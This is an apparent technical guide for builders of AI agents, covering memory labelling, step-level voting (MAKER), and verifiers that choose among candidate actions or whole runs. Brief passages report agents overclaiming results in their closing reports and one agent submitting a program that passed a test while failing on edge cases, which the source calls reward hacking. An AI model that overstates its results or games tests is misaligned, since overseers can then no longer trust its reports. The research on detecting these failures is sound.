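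Some information doesn't belong in long-term memory. The documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, recommends saving durable information and leaving out the temporary status of a task. For example, a note that the call with Reyes is booked may be false by tomorrow, and the agent can check the calendar instead.

### How to label it

A stored entry should record the grounds for a belief and its date. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a system that attaches a score, a confidence level, a verdict and the time of the check to each memory. These labels affect which memories the system later retrieves, merges or archives. The note suggested earlier for Reyes ("Eastern assumed from phone number, not confirmed") would also need a date and an instruction, such as "Ask before booking."

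The instruction matters because agents often ignore a label that doesn't tell them what to do. When Xu and colleagues added the service's version number to a memory file, the loss from outdated experience fell only from 27 to 20 percentage points. Adding the current documentation reduced it to 10. A harness can also enforce the label, for example by blocking a booking that relies on an unconfirmed time zone.

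The harness should also record which memories were in the context during each run. If a memory turns out to be wrong, the builder can find the trajectories and later notes that may have inherited the error.

### When to re-check it

An expiry date should depend on how often a fact changes and how much harm a mistake would do. If 1% of clients change time zone each month, the chance that a confirmed time zone is still correct after t months is 0.99^t. Given the values assumed earlier for the harm of a wrong booking and the inconvenience of a question, the agent should ask again when the chance that the time zone is wrong exceeds 5%, which happens after about five months.

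GitHub deletes any stored fact that Copilot hasn't used for 28 days, and the timer may restart when Copilot successfully checks and uses the fact. This keeps the memory small, but whether it removes a wrong fact that Copilot uses regularly depends on how well the check catches errors.

Facts about code are fairly easy to check. Copilot stores each fact with references to the lines that support it, and the agent reads those lines before relying on the fact. When GitHub planted false memories with references to irrelevant or nonexistent lines, the agents consistently noticed and corrected them. A false memory with a plausible source would be harder to catch. If the agent looked up the source for Reyes's time zone, it would find a New York phone number in her signature. A useful check therefore has to determine whether the source supports the conclusion as well as whether it exists.

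An agent should also check the result after using a remembered procedure, since the documentation may not mention a change. For example, an agent that creates a calendar event from memory should read the event back before it reports success. If checking every action is impractical, the harness can require a check for actions that are hard to undo and for the first use of a procedure after a long gap.

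### How to remove an error

When a memory proves wrong, replacing it with a correct one is better than just deleting it. *StateWise* (2026) compares agents with a correct record, a corrupted one or none. Removing the corrupted record reduced the harm but left the agents without information they needed to finish the task. The calendar agent should therefore save that Reyes is in Denver and who confirmed it. The harness should also mark the four stored bookings as mistakes, so that a model doesn't later infer the old time from them.

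A builder should also check what deleting a memory does in a particular product. According to VS Code, asking the agent to forget a memory stored in the cloud only lowers its rating. To delete it permanently, the user has to go to the settings on GitHub.

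## Sampling several candidates at each step and choosing one

Before each step, a harness can sample several candidate actions from the model, carry out one and discard the rest. A mistaken action that is rejected never enters the agent's context or memory, so later steps can't build on it or imitate it. It also changes no files, calendars or databases. The method needs only one copy of the environment, whereas choosing among complete trajectories normally requires a separate copy for each run.

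The drawback is that the harness has to choose before anyone can see what the actions do. It can take the most common action, or it can use a verifier, a model or program that scores or compares the candidates. The model that produces the candidates is called the generator. Voting for the most common action works if right actions tend to match and wrong ones don't. A verifier can choose an action that appears only once among the candidates, but it has to be able to recognise a good one.

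### MAKER: a vote at every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks of different sizes has to move from the first of three pegs to the third. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests by other researchers, leading models that had to produce the whole list of moves usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate dropped to zero.

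Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, makes every move in a separate call with a fresh context. For each move, the harness does the following:

1. It gives the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk, and nothing else from the history.
2. It asks for the next move and the position that results from it.
3. It discards the response if it is too long or breaks the required format, and samples another.
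4. Otherwise it counts the response as one vote for that exact combination of move and position.
5. It keeps sampling until one combination is k votes ahead of every other.
6. It records the winning move and passes the winning position on to the next call.

Each call includes only the last move and position from the model's earlier answers, so the model has almost no past mistakes to imitate. But if a wrong position won a vote, every later call would start from it, and MAKER has no check that would expose the error. Each vote therefore has to be almost certain to be right.

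### How large a lead the winner needs

Let p be the probability that one response is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong responses give the same answer. Suppose the right answer wins after j wrong votes. It then has k + j votes, and the probability of getting those votes in that particular order is p^(k+j) × (1 − p)^j. If we turn every right vote in this sequence into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one, the wrong answer wins, and the probability is p^j × (1 − p)^(k+j). Dividing the first probability by the second gives (p/(1 − p))^k, whatever j was. Every sequence that the right answer wins has exactly one such partner, so the right answer is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely to win as the wrong one. One of them must win eventually, so the probability that the step is right is:

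p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

For p = 0.99, the odds that a single vote is correct are 99 to 1. A lead of three votes raises the odds that the chosen answer is correct to 99³, or 970,299 to 1, and a lead of four raises them to about 96 million to 1. The whole task succeeds only if all 1,048,575 steps are correct, so we convert the odds for one step to a probability and raise it to that power.

| Lead k | Chance that a step is wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right | Average votes per step |
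|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Increasing the required lead from three votes to four takes a third more votes and raises the chance of success from 34% to 99%. Each vote added to the lead makes a wrong step about 99 times less likely, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. In general, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

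The same mathematics is why each call makes only one move. If a call made m moves, all of them would be right with probability p^m, and two correct responses would have to match in every move. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the total cost is then proportional to 1/p^(m−1). With p = 0.99, calls of 100 moves would cost 2.7 times as much as single moves, and calls of 1,000 moves about 23,000 times as much. The formula leaves out the savings from repeating the prompt less often, so in practice the cheapest length could be somewhat more than one move.

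### The million-step run

Meyerson and colleagues first tested several models on a random sample of steps. Of the proprietary models, o3-mini made the fewest errors and gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token, but gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest expected cost for the whole task, given the number of votes each model would need. They chose k = 3, the smallest lead in votes predicted to give at least a 95% chance of a perfect run. According to the formula, this requires an error rate below about 0.36%, so gpt-4.1-mini must have been more accurate than the 99% in the table.

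The run solved the 20-disk puzzle with zero errors. Three valid responses were enough to decide most steps, and the number of undecided steps fell exponentially with each further round of voting.

One step, number 10,241, took 18 rounds. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In the two wrong responses that the paper prints, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. Both responses give the same move, but one adds disk 13 at the start of the list and the other at the end, so MAKER counted them as different answers. Comparing only the moves would have combined them into one wrong answer with more support, so requiring exact matches happened to help here.

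### Discarding suspicious responses

MAKER discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or broke the format, for example by leaving a disk out of the position or listing it twice. In early tests, the researchers used a program that repaired common formatting errors, but they dropped it because a malformed answer often meant that the model's reasoning had already gone wrong. Very long answers were a similar sign. In one, the model failed to account for disk 1 lying on disk 2 and so found three legal moves, although the instructions said there was only one. It then went over the same moves repeatedly until it reached a limit of 2,048 tokens.

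Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with around 0.1% for shorter ones. Long responses were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it had a larger effect on how often errors coincided. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on no more than one or two of the million steps. With a high length limit, both were wrong much more often, especially when using the program that repaired malformed answers. Discarding long and malformed responses made these coincidences less common but did not eliminate them.

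That is more useful than slightly higher average accuracy, because a step goes wrong only when several votes are wrong together. A builder should still set the length limit from trial runs on the actual task. If some steps need long reasoning, a limit like MAKER's could discard correct answers and keep short, wrong ones.

### How far step-level voting carries

The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The prompt contained a strategy that determines every move: if the last move didn't involve disk 1, move disk 1 one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve disk 1. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy because they wanted to test whether a model can carry out a plan rather than find one. The list of disks described the state completely, and nothing outside the text could change it. Every step had one right answer, which a program could match exactly.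 Because the right answers were known, the researchers could also measure p before they chose k.

They report a small experiment in which gpt-4.1-mini also had to break the task into parts itself. The task was to multiply two large numbers, which still has one checkable answer. Agents proposed ways to split up the multiplication, and other agents voted on the proposals and on the results. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

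Most agents work under harder conditions. The calendar agent doesn't know the full state of the world, since Reyes's time zone isn't in its context. Good actions can also take many forms, as when two different commands produce the same file. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) points out that when there are many possible answers, votes scatter and no answer gets a majority. Scattering can also help, as *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) notes, because the right answer can come first without a majority if the wrong answers split the other votes. To get that benefit, a harness would have to count equivalent right actions together. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could decide which answers are equivalent, though it would make some errors.

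Voting fails when a wrong answer is the most likely one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If voting continues until one answer leads by three, the right answer wins only 23% of the time, and with a required lead of ten, it wins under 2% of the time. If most of the calendar agent's samples wrongly assume Eastern time, voting will almost always lead it to book the wrong hour.

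*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of situations in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Adding voters doesn't help in those situations, which can be common when questions are hard. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), majority voting hurt one family of small models on 56.6% of 198 difficult science questions, and another family on 65.7%. Agreement among the samples didn't reliably show which answers were right, so the researchers couldn't use it to decide when to vote.

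Using different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Shared errors are only part of the explanation, because a vote also counts weak models' answers as much as the best model's. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each sample, which might make samples less likely to share errors that depend on a particular phrasing, but wouldn't help if every version of the prompt lacks a necessary fact.

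### Why voting barely helped with the running sum

Sinha and colleagues also tried voting on their running-sum task. Gemma3-12B answered each turn many times without writing out any reasoning, and the most common total became its answer. To make the comparison fair, they took enough samples to use about as many tokens as one answer with step-by-step reasoning. Voting did only slightly better than a single sample, and when each turn had two numbers to add, it did much worse than step-by-step reasoning.

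If the samples' errors had been independent, the gain would have been far larger. When a model is right on 95% of turns, a majority of five independent votes is wrong only about 0.1% of the time, which extends the 50% horizon from about 13 turns to about 600. The samples were probably making many of the same mistakes.

A comparison with MAKER suggests two reasons. MAKER's model, gpt-4.1-mini, is not a reasoning model, but it wrote a few hundred tokens of analysis before each move. Gemma3-12B had to do a lookup and an addition with no intermediate text, and if a model can't do a sum reliably without it, many of its samples may be wrong in the same way. Sinha and colleagues' samples also shared a history. After a few wrong totals, the model generated every sample from a history with the same faulty examples, which raise the error rate for all of them, while MAKER removes the history before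 each vote. No experiment has varied these two differences separately, so we don't know how much each contributed.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that for long tasks, sampling in parallel can't replace reasoning in sequence. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* makes a more general comparison between several samples and one answer that uses the same total budget for longer thinking. More samples eventually stop helping because some errors are common to all of them, and longer thinking eventually stops helping too. The better choice is the one with the lower error floor. A builder whose model answers without reasoning should probably turn reasoning on before adding voting across samples.

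### Letting a second model choose the action

A verifier is more practical than a vote when good actions rarely match word for word. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a verifier on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. At every turn, the generator proposed four or eight actions. A second model read the task, the history and the candidates, but not the reasoning behind them, and chose the action it judged most likely to make progress. The harness then ran only that action.

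The generators were Qwen3.6-35B and K2-Horizon-375B, and the verifiers were Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each agent attempted every task four times. The success rates in the table are averages over the two verifiers, and the ranges show the difference between them.

| Generator | Candidates per turn | Tasks completed | Average turns | Output tokens, relative to one candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
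| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5% | 65 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8% | 40–41 | 5.2–5.7 |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2% | 34 | 8.2–8.7 |
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3% | 70 | 1 |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9% | 41 | 3.6–3.9 |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7% | 34–37 | 5.6–6.3 |

Eight candidates worked better than four for Qwen3.6 but not for K2-Horizon. Two candidates gave about the same results as one. The token figures cover only what the models wrote. The verifier also has to read the whole history at every turn, so the total number of tokens processed is higher.

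The agents took 40% to 50% fewer turns, partly because each turn did more. Compared with a random choice among the candidates, the verifiers more often chose actions that edited a file or ran a test over those that only read something, and they tended to choose longer actions that chained several commands. They also screened out malformed tool calls and, for Qwen3.6, avoided repeating commands that had already failed.

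The two generators improved in different ways. With eight candidates, Qwen3.6 submitted wrong work in 34.6% of attempts, down from 44.9%. K2-Horizon submitted wrong work about as often as before but almost stopped running out of context, which had ended 4.2% of its attempts. Both hit the eight-hour time limit slightly more often, because generating and comparing candidates takes time.

Bhandari and colleagues also had a language model look for bad habits in 360 trajectories from 36 of the tasks. With eight candidates, the share in which the agent got stuck in a loop fell from 42% to 24% for Qwen3.6 and from 24% to 8% for K2-Horizon. The share with overclaimed results fell from 69% to 50% for Qwen3.6 but rose from 28% to 30% for K2-Horizon, so a harness that picks better actions still needs to check the agent's closing report. The judge was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had also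 served as one of the verifiers, so it may have favoured the kind of behaviour it tends to select.

### When choosing actions improves the agent

A verifier doesn't have to be right at every turn. Bhandari and colleagues give a condition in terms of an action's advantage, written A(s, a). This is the difference that taking action a in situation s makes to the expected result, compared with the generator's average action there, if the generator then finishes the task alone. The agent does at least as well as the generator as long as:

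average of A(s, a) ≥ 0

The average covers the situations the agent actually meets and the actions the verifier chooses in them. If a chosen action raises the chance of success from 50% to 52%, its advantage is 0.02. Good choices at other turns can outweigh a poor one.

If we count only whether the task succeeds in the end, these advantages add up to the total gain. Qwen3.6 gained 7.7 percentage points over about 34 turns, or roughly 0.2 points per turn. An average improvement that small would be hard to see by reading individual choices. Because small effects add up, a verifier with a slight bias towards bad actions could substantially lower the chance of success on a long task.

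### The verifiers were stronger than the generators

Bhandari and colleagues put Kimi-K3's own success rate on these tasks at about 88%, and give 82% and 90% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Some of these numbers come from a different harness, but both models were clearly better at the tasks than either generator. The improvement may therefore come largely from a strong model guiding a weaker one. ReDAct, which handed uncertain steps to a larger model, relied on a similar advantage, but its larger model could also propose its own action.

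Kimi-K3 wrote 89,000 to 98,000 tokens per attempt just to choose among Qwen3.6's candidates, while Qwen3.6 working alone wrote 50,000 tokens in a whole attempt. A builder who can afford to run Kimi-K3 at every turn might get better results by giving it the task. The researchers didn't run the verifiers as agents in the same harness, so this is untested. They describe their work as more of a thought experiment than a practical method. A builder may still have reason to keep the weaker generator, for example if they trained it for a particular job, but the case for the method would be much stronger if a cheap verifier were enough.

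### Mid-Harness and weak verifiers

*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with TMAX-9B, a small model trained for command-line work, as the generator. It attempted 98 tasks from TerminalBench-Lite three times each. With one candidate per step, it completed 50.0%. The table shows the results when different verifiers chose among four or eight candidates.

| Verifier | Four candidates | Eight candidates |
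|---|---|---|
| TMAX-9B, seeing all candidates at once | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B, comparing two at a time | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B after training, comparing two at a time | 55.4% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, seeing all candidates at once | 64.6% | 68.0% |

Extra candidates barely helped when TMAX-9B had to pick from the full list of its own candidates. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the verifier and the same generator, the success rate was 18 points higher than the single-candidate agent's. The small model was evidently producing good actions that it couldn't pick out itself. With 294 attempts per setting, the standard error of each figure is about three points, so the smaller differences in the table could be chance, but the gap between the strong and weak verifiers is too large to be.

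Comparing two candidates is easier than ranking eight. In Kang and colleagues' version, the verifier scores both candidates from 1 to 10 and names the better one. The software arranges eight candidates in a ring, compares neighbours, and then compares each of the four best with the others, which takes 22 to 25 comparisons in total. It chooses the candidate with the best record, counting clear wins more than narrow ones. Scoring each candidate separately was only slightly better than showing the verifier the whole list.

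The comparisons took about 126,000 tokens of verifier output per attempt, compared with 600 when the verifier saw the whole list. Asking the verifier for a single letter instead of an explanation reduced the estimated cost of the 9B agent by more than a fifth and slightly raised its success rate. The same change lowered the success rates of the 4B and 27B versions, so a builder would have to test it.

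Kang and colleagues then trained TMAX-9B on about 117,000 comparisons made by GPT-5.6 Sol. On a separate set of tasks, the trained verifier agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol about the best candidate in 58% of situations, up from 39%. Another model reviewed the remaining disagreements and found 1,810 clear mistakes by the trained verifier. About two-thirds of these concerned what a command would do or whether it could run in the current environment. Such questions are hard to answer before execution, and running the command would often settle them. Agreement fell from 68% in the first four turns of a task to 54% in turns 17 to 32.

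A model can still benefit somewhat from judging its own candidates. Across seven combinations of models, benchmarks and harnesses, comparisons by an untrained verifier never lowered the success rate and usually raised it by one to six percentage points. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they raised TMAX-9B's success rate from 21.7% to 27.3%. With a trained verifier, the rate was 26.6%, so training brought no further gain there.

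*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports similar gains from choosing at each step. On TauBench, a simulation of customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 48.7% of tasks with one candidate, 54.0% with three and 55.7% with nine. Most of the gain came from the first two extra candidates.

### Where to spend the extra samples

For many routine steps, such as listing the files in a folder, an agent needs only one candidate. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a coding agent that samples alternatives only when needed. A small verifier scores the first action that the generator proposes, and the system uses this score to decide whether to sample others. Bhandari and colleagues also suggest choosing among candidates at only a few turns. It would be sensible to start with actions that the harness can't undo, such as sending an invitation or a payment, because rejecting a mistake helps most there.

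The candidates also have to include a good action. Suppose one in ten of the calendar agent's samples is a question asking Reyes for her time zone, and the rest book the call at 15:00. Four candidates will include the question 34% of the time, and eight will 57% of the time. A vote would almost always reject the question because it is in the minority. A verifier could choose it, but only if it detects that the booking is based on a guess.

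The instructions Bhandari and colleagues used might not lead a verifier to do that, because they call for progress. Their verifiers tended to choose actions that did something over actions that only looked something up. This reduces aimless reading in a coding task, but in the calendar task it could lead a verifier to choose the booking over the question. A builder who wants fewer guesses could instead tell the verifier to reject any action containing a value with no source in the context.

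## Sampling whole trajectories and filtering or choosing among them

A harness can let the agent attempt the whole task several times and compare the results. It then has more evidence than when it chooses among candidate actions, which it has to judge before they run. A finished attempt leaves files, records or an answer that a program can test. But each extra attempt takes the compute of another full run, and mistakes still build up within each one.

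The procedure has four steps:

1. The harness makes a separate copy of the starting environment for each run.
2. The agent attempts the task in each copy without seeing the other attempts.
3. The harness discards attempts that fail a test, such as code that doesn't compile.
4. It chooses among the rest by vote, by score or by comparing them in pairs, and keeps only the chosen result.

### From voting on answers to filtering by confidence

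The method goes back to self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google introduced in 2022. A model answers the same question several times, reasoning differently each time, and the most common final answer is selected. Because only the final answers are compared, the method suits maths problems with a numerical result.

DeepConf, a method from 2025, adds a confidence filter to the vote. It uses token probabilities to measure how confident the model was during each stretch of its reasoning. It drops the attempts with the least confident stretches and gives more weight to the more confident of those that remain. It can also stop an attempt as soon as confidence falls too low, which saves tokens. Like other methods based on confidence, it can't catch a confident mistake, and it might even discard the one run in which the model was unsure.

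Correct runs by an agent, like correct single actions, can differ in wording. Instead of comparing the text, a harness can sometimes vote on the runs' results, such as the hour of a booking or the output of two programs on the same input. When it can't, it needs a verifier to choose among the runs.

### Having a correct run and choosing it

If an agent completes a task in half of its attempts and the attempts are independent, five attempts all fail with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so at least one succeeds about 97% of the time. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that an agent solves in a single attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. Here pass@1 is 50% and pass@5 is about 97%.

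The harness still has to pick a correct run. Let p be the agent's success rate, a the share of correct runs that a filter accepts, and b the share of wrong runs that it accepts. If the harness picks at random among the accepted runs, the chance that its pick is correct is:

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

With p = 0.5, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, this gives 0.45/0.60, or 75%. The result doesn't depend on the number of runs. More runs make the filter more likely to accept at least one, but wrong accepted runs grow in proportion to correct ones, so 500 runs also give 75%. The filter multiplies the agent's odds of being right by a/b, which is 3 here.

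Current models can be worse filters than this. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six models judge whether agents' runs had failed. On 600 software runs, about half of them correct, the published figures imply that GPT-5.5 accepted 45% of the correct runs and 18% of the failed ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 83% and 68%. If an agent succeeded half the time, 72% of the runs GPT-5.5 accepted would be correct, compared with 55% for Claude Opus 4.6.

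Assuming that runs are independent is also optimistic. Some tasks are hard for an agent on every run, so its failures concentrate on those tasks. In the table, average success stays at 50%, but its spread across tasks varies. The last column assumes many runs and the filter described above.

| Success rate per task | At least one correct run in five | Correct pick after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 97% | 75% |
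| 90% on half the tasks, 10% on the rest | 70% | 61% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 50% | 50% |

The same effect appears in real runs. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.1% of its runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with five runs for each of 89 tasks. If failures had been independent, about one task in 7,000 would have failed all five times. Instead, 7.9% did, so always choosing the best of the five runs would have solved only 92.1%. The paper also reports results for one run from each of three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, where the average success rate was 76.1%. At least one run succeeded on 84.4% of the tasks, compared with the 98.6% expected if failures were independent, so the failures were still correlated across different models.

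Some shared failures may come from the tests. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks and released the corrected tasks as version 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents, so results on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

### Scores built from token probabilities

A verifier that rates runs with whole numbers often gives a correct run and a wrong one the same score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* avoids most ties by using the probabilities behind the rating. The verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the task and two runs and rates each run on a scale of 20 letters, which stand for 1 to 20 points. The software then averages the points over all the letters, weighted by their probabilities. If the verifier gives one run a 60% chance of 15 points and a 40% chance of 16, the run scores 15.4. Another run with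 90% on 15 and 10% on 16 scores 15.1. An ordinary judge, which reports only the most probable letter, would give both runs 15.

The software repeats this K times for each of C criteria and takes the average:

R = (1/CK) × Σ (probability of a letter × its points)

The sum covers all letters, criteria and repetitions. The main experiments used eight repetitions and three criteria: whether the run meets the task's requirements, whether its output has the expected form, and whether its logs are free of errors. The software then rescales R to a range from 0 to 1 and turns the difference between two runs into a preference:

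P(A is better than B) = 1/(1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

It adds up these preferences in a ring tournament like the one in Mid-Harness.

In one example, two runs had both made a database query faster, but only one had properly checked that the results stayed the same, and the other failed the benchmark's test. In 100 evaluations on a five-point scale, an ordinary judge preferred the correct run 12 times and tied the two 88 times. Averaging over probabilities chose the correct run 69 times on the same scale and 77 times on the 20-letter scale, with no ties on either. Tossing a coin for each of the ordinary judge's ties would have given about 56 correct choices, so the improvement is smaller than the rise from 12 to 77 suggests.

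Across many pairs of one correct and one failed run, repeating the verifier's ratings 16 times raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Using all three criteria gave 78.3%, while using only one gave 75.2% to 76.4%. Repetition averages out random variation in the ratings, but it can't correct an error that the verifier makes every time.

| Candidate runs | Random choice | Verifier's choice | Perfect choice |
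|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, five runs by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one run from each of three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The verifier achieved 38% of the possible gain on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench. On SWE-bench, always taking the run by Claude Opus 4.5 would have solved 76.8% of tasks, so running two more models and a verifier added only 1.4 points.

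The gain was larger with 20 runs per task from a weaker agent. Picking a run at random solved 52.6% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, while picking one by comparing every pair of runs solved 67.4%. A tournament with half as many comparisons solved 66.3%.

### Scout, a small verifier trained on located mistakes

Rahman and colleagues trained a verifier to find where a run went wrong, using runs in which people had marked each step as correct or incorrect. A step counted as a mistake if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and led away from a solution. The best of the largest models identified the exact step of the first mistake in only 27% of failed software runs and 32% of failed terminal runs.

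The new verifier, Scout, is a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. Its training data needed an explanation for each label, so the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the labels and had it write a step-by-step analysis. They kept an analysis only if its verdicts matched every label. This ensures that the verdicts are correct, but the reasoning may still be wrong because Gemini was given the labels in advance.

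Rahman and colleagues first trained Scout to imitate these analyses and then trained it with reinforcement learning. Only about 9% of the steps were mistakes, so a verifier could score well on many measures by approving every step. If the reward were the average of the share of correct steps approved and the share of mistakes caught, approving every step would earn (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5. They multiplied the two shares instead, so approving every step earns zero. They combined this product with a smaller reward for correctly judging whether the whole run had failed.

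Scout assigns each run a probability of being correct, and the harness picks the run with the highest probability. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved when different verifiers chose from the same runs.

| Verifier | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |

The runs, 445 for Terminal-Bench and 1,498 for SWE-bench, came from the first release of LLM-as-a-Verifier. For that release, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times on each Terminal-Bench task. Picking one of these runs at random solved 81.8% of tasks, and their verifier raised this to 86.4%. Scout added 8.4 points to that baseline.

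The exact size of the gain is doubtful, however. A perfect choice from those five runs appears to solve 80 of the 89 tasks, or 89.9%, so no verifier choosing from them should reach 90.2%. Also, 90.2% of 89 tasks is not a whole number. Scout may have chosen from slightly different runs, or the figure may be an average of several selections.

On SWE-bench, the candidates came from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Rahman and colleagues compare Scout's 78.0% with the 75.6% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored alone. A random choice from this mixed set would be a better baseline. In the later set, which had one run from each of three models, random choice scored 76.1% and perfect choice 84.4%, but these figures are only a rough guide because the models were different.

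They also compare Scout's result on Terminal-Bench with GPT-5.4's 81.8%. The comparison is uneven because Scout chose among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 at each task, whereas GPT-5.4 had one attempt. A fair test would give GPT-5.4 five attempts and let Scout choose among them.

Most of Scout's training runs came from Terminal-Bench and the rest from versions of SWE-bench, so Scout may have learned something about the test tasks. BixBench, a set of biological data analyses, was not in its training, so the result there is more reliable evidence that the skill transfers. With 16 runs per task, Scout raised success on BixBench from 50.1% to 53.2%.

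### Gathering evidence instead of scores

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, object that LLM-as-a-Verifier gives scores that are too close together. They examined 180 runs from 36 tasks, each of which had both successful and failed runs. They found that 139 of the scores lay between 0.45 and 0.55, and that in 14 tasks the scores of the best two runs differed by less than 0.02.

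The formula may explain some of this clustering. R ranges from 0 to 1, so even a run that scores 1 gets a preference of only 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, over a run that scores 0. The formula narrows the gaps between scores without changing their order, so small gaps alone don't show that the choices are bad. A more serious objection is that the verifier reads only the record of the run, so it can't detect a missing file if the record wrongly suggests that the file exists.

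Their system therefore inspects the environment the agent left behind. A model given the task but not the agent's work first writes a list of conditions for success, so the agent can't make its own task easier. Other models propose a check for each condition, run it and review the evidence. Ordinary code then combines the results into a verdict. A run counts as refuted if there is a demonstrated counterexample to a required condition, and as unverified if only its own record supports it.

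Sun and colleagues tested this on five runs for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. All five runs passed on 50 tasks and none passed on three, so the choice of run mattered only on the other 36. Their system chose a passing run on 30 of those, compared with 24 for LLM-as-a-Verifier using the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. This brought the totals to 80 and 74 of the 89 tasks, while perfect selection would have reached 86.

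The comparison favours the new system in two ways. First, LLM-as-a-Verifier normally uses token probabilities, but here GPT-5.6 Luna wrote its scores as text. A published result that used token probabilities and a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, comes to about 28 of the 36. Second, Sun and colleagues counted a task as solved if any run tied for first place was correct. A system that chooses from a few verdicts will produce more ties than one that gives continuous scores. In practice, a harness has to submit one run, so it would sometimes pick the wrong one from a tie.

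The six failures show how executed checks go wrong. In two tasks, the system approved a wrong run because its checks relied on files the agent had produced. In two others, it rejected the only correct run because it read a requirement too literally. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive check, in one case because the check needed an image model that wasn't available.

In one case, an executed check found a fault the benchmark had missed. The task was to write a fast program that finds a matrix's largest eigenvalue and the matching eigenvector. The official test used one random matrix of each size, and the agent's program passed. The verifier ran the program on 4,083 matrices and found one, with entries near 10²³, where rounding made the answer wrong. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning the agent satisfied the test without doing the task. It could also be an ordinary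 numerical bug, although the agent had seen a similar failure in its own testing and submitted the program anyway.

The checks can also run while the agent is working. When the system returned counterexamples, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 63 on its own, but took about ten times as long.

### Trying again only after a failed check

A harness can produce runs one at a time instead of all in advance, testing each result and restoring the starting state for another attempt only if the test fails. With a 50% success rate, a perfect test and a limit of five runs, this takes 1.9 runs on average.

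In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026) gave an agent up to two attempts at a task. The agent's own model, usually GPT-5.5, read the public rules and tool descriptions of a simulated workplace and wrote its own checks without seeing any right answers. If the first attempt failed a check, the agent received a short description of the problem and tried again. If neither attempt passed, the harness kept the first unless the second scored at least 0.30 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

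These checks approved only 6% of the airline tasks, although the agent completed about two-thirds of them correctly. But wrongly rejecting a good attempt usually does no more than trigger a retry, because the harness tends to keep the first attempt. In an experiment with five repeats, removing the second attempt lowered success by 7.8 percentage points.

Asgari and colleagues also tried adjusting the checks with ten labelled tasks per workplace. In four workplaces, the adjusted checks rejected 23% to 26% of correct attempts and accepted 13% to 53% of wrong ones. The second attempt raised success by 1.0 to 4.6 points. The gain was largest in the telecom tasks, where the checks accepted the fewest wrong attempts.

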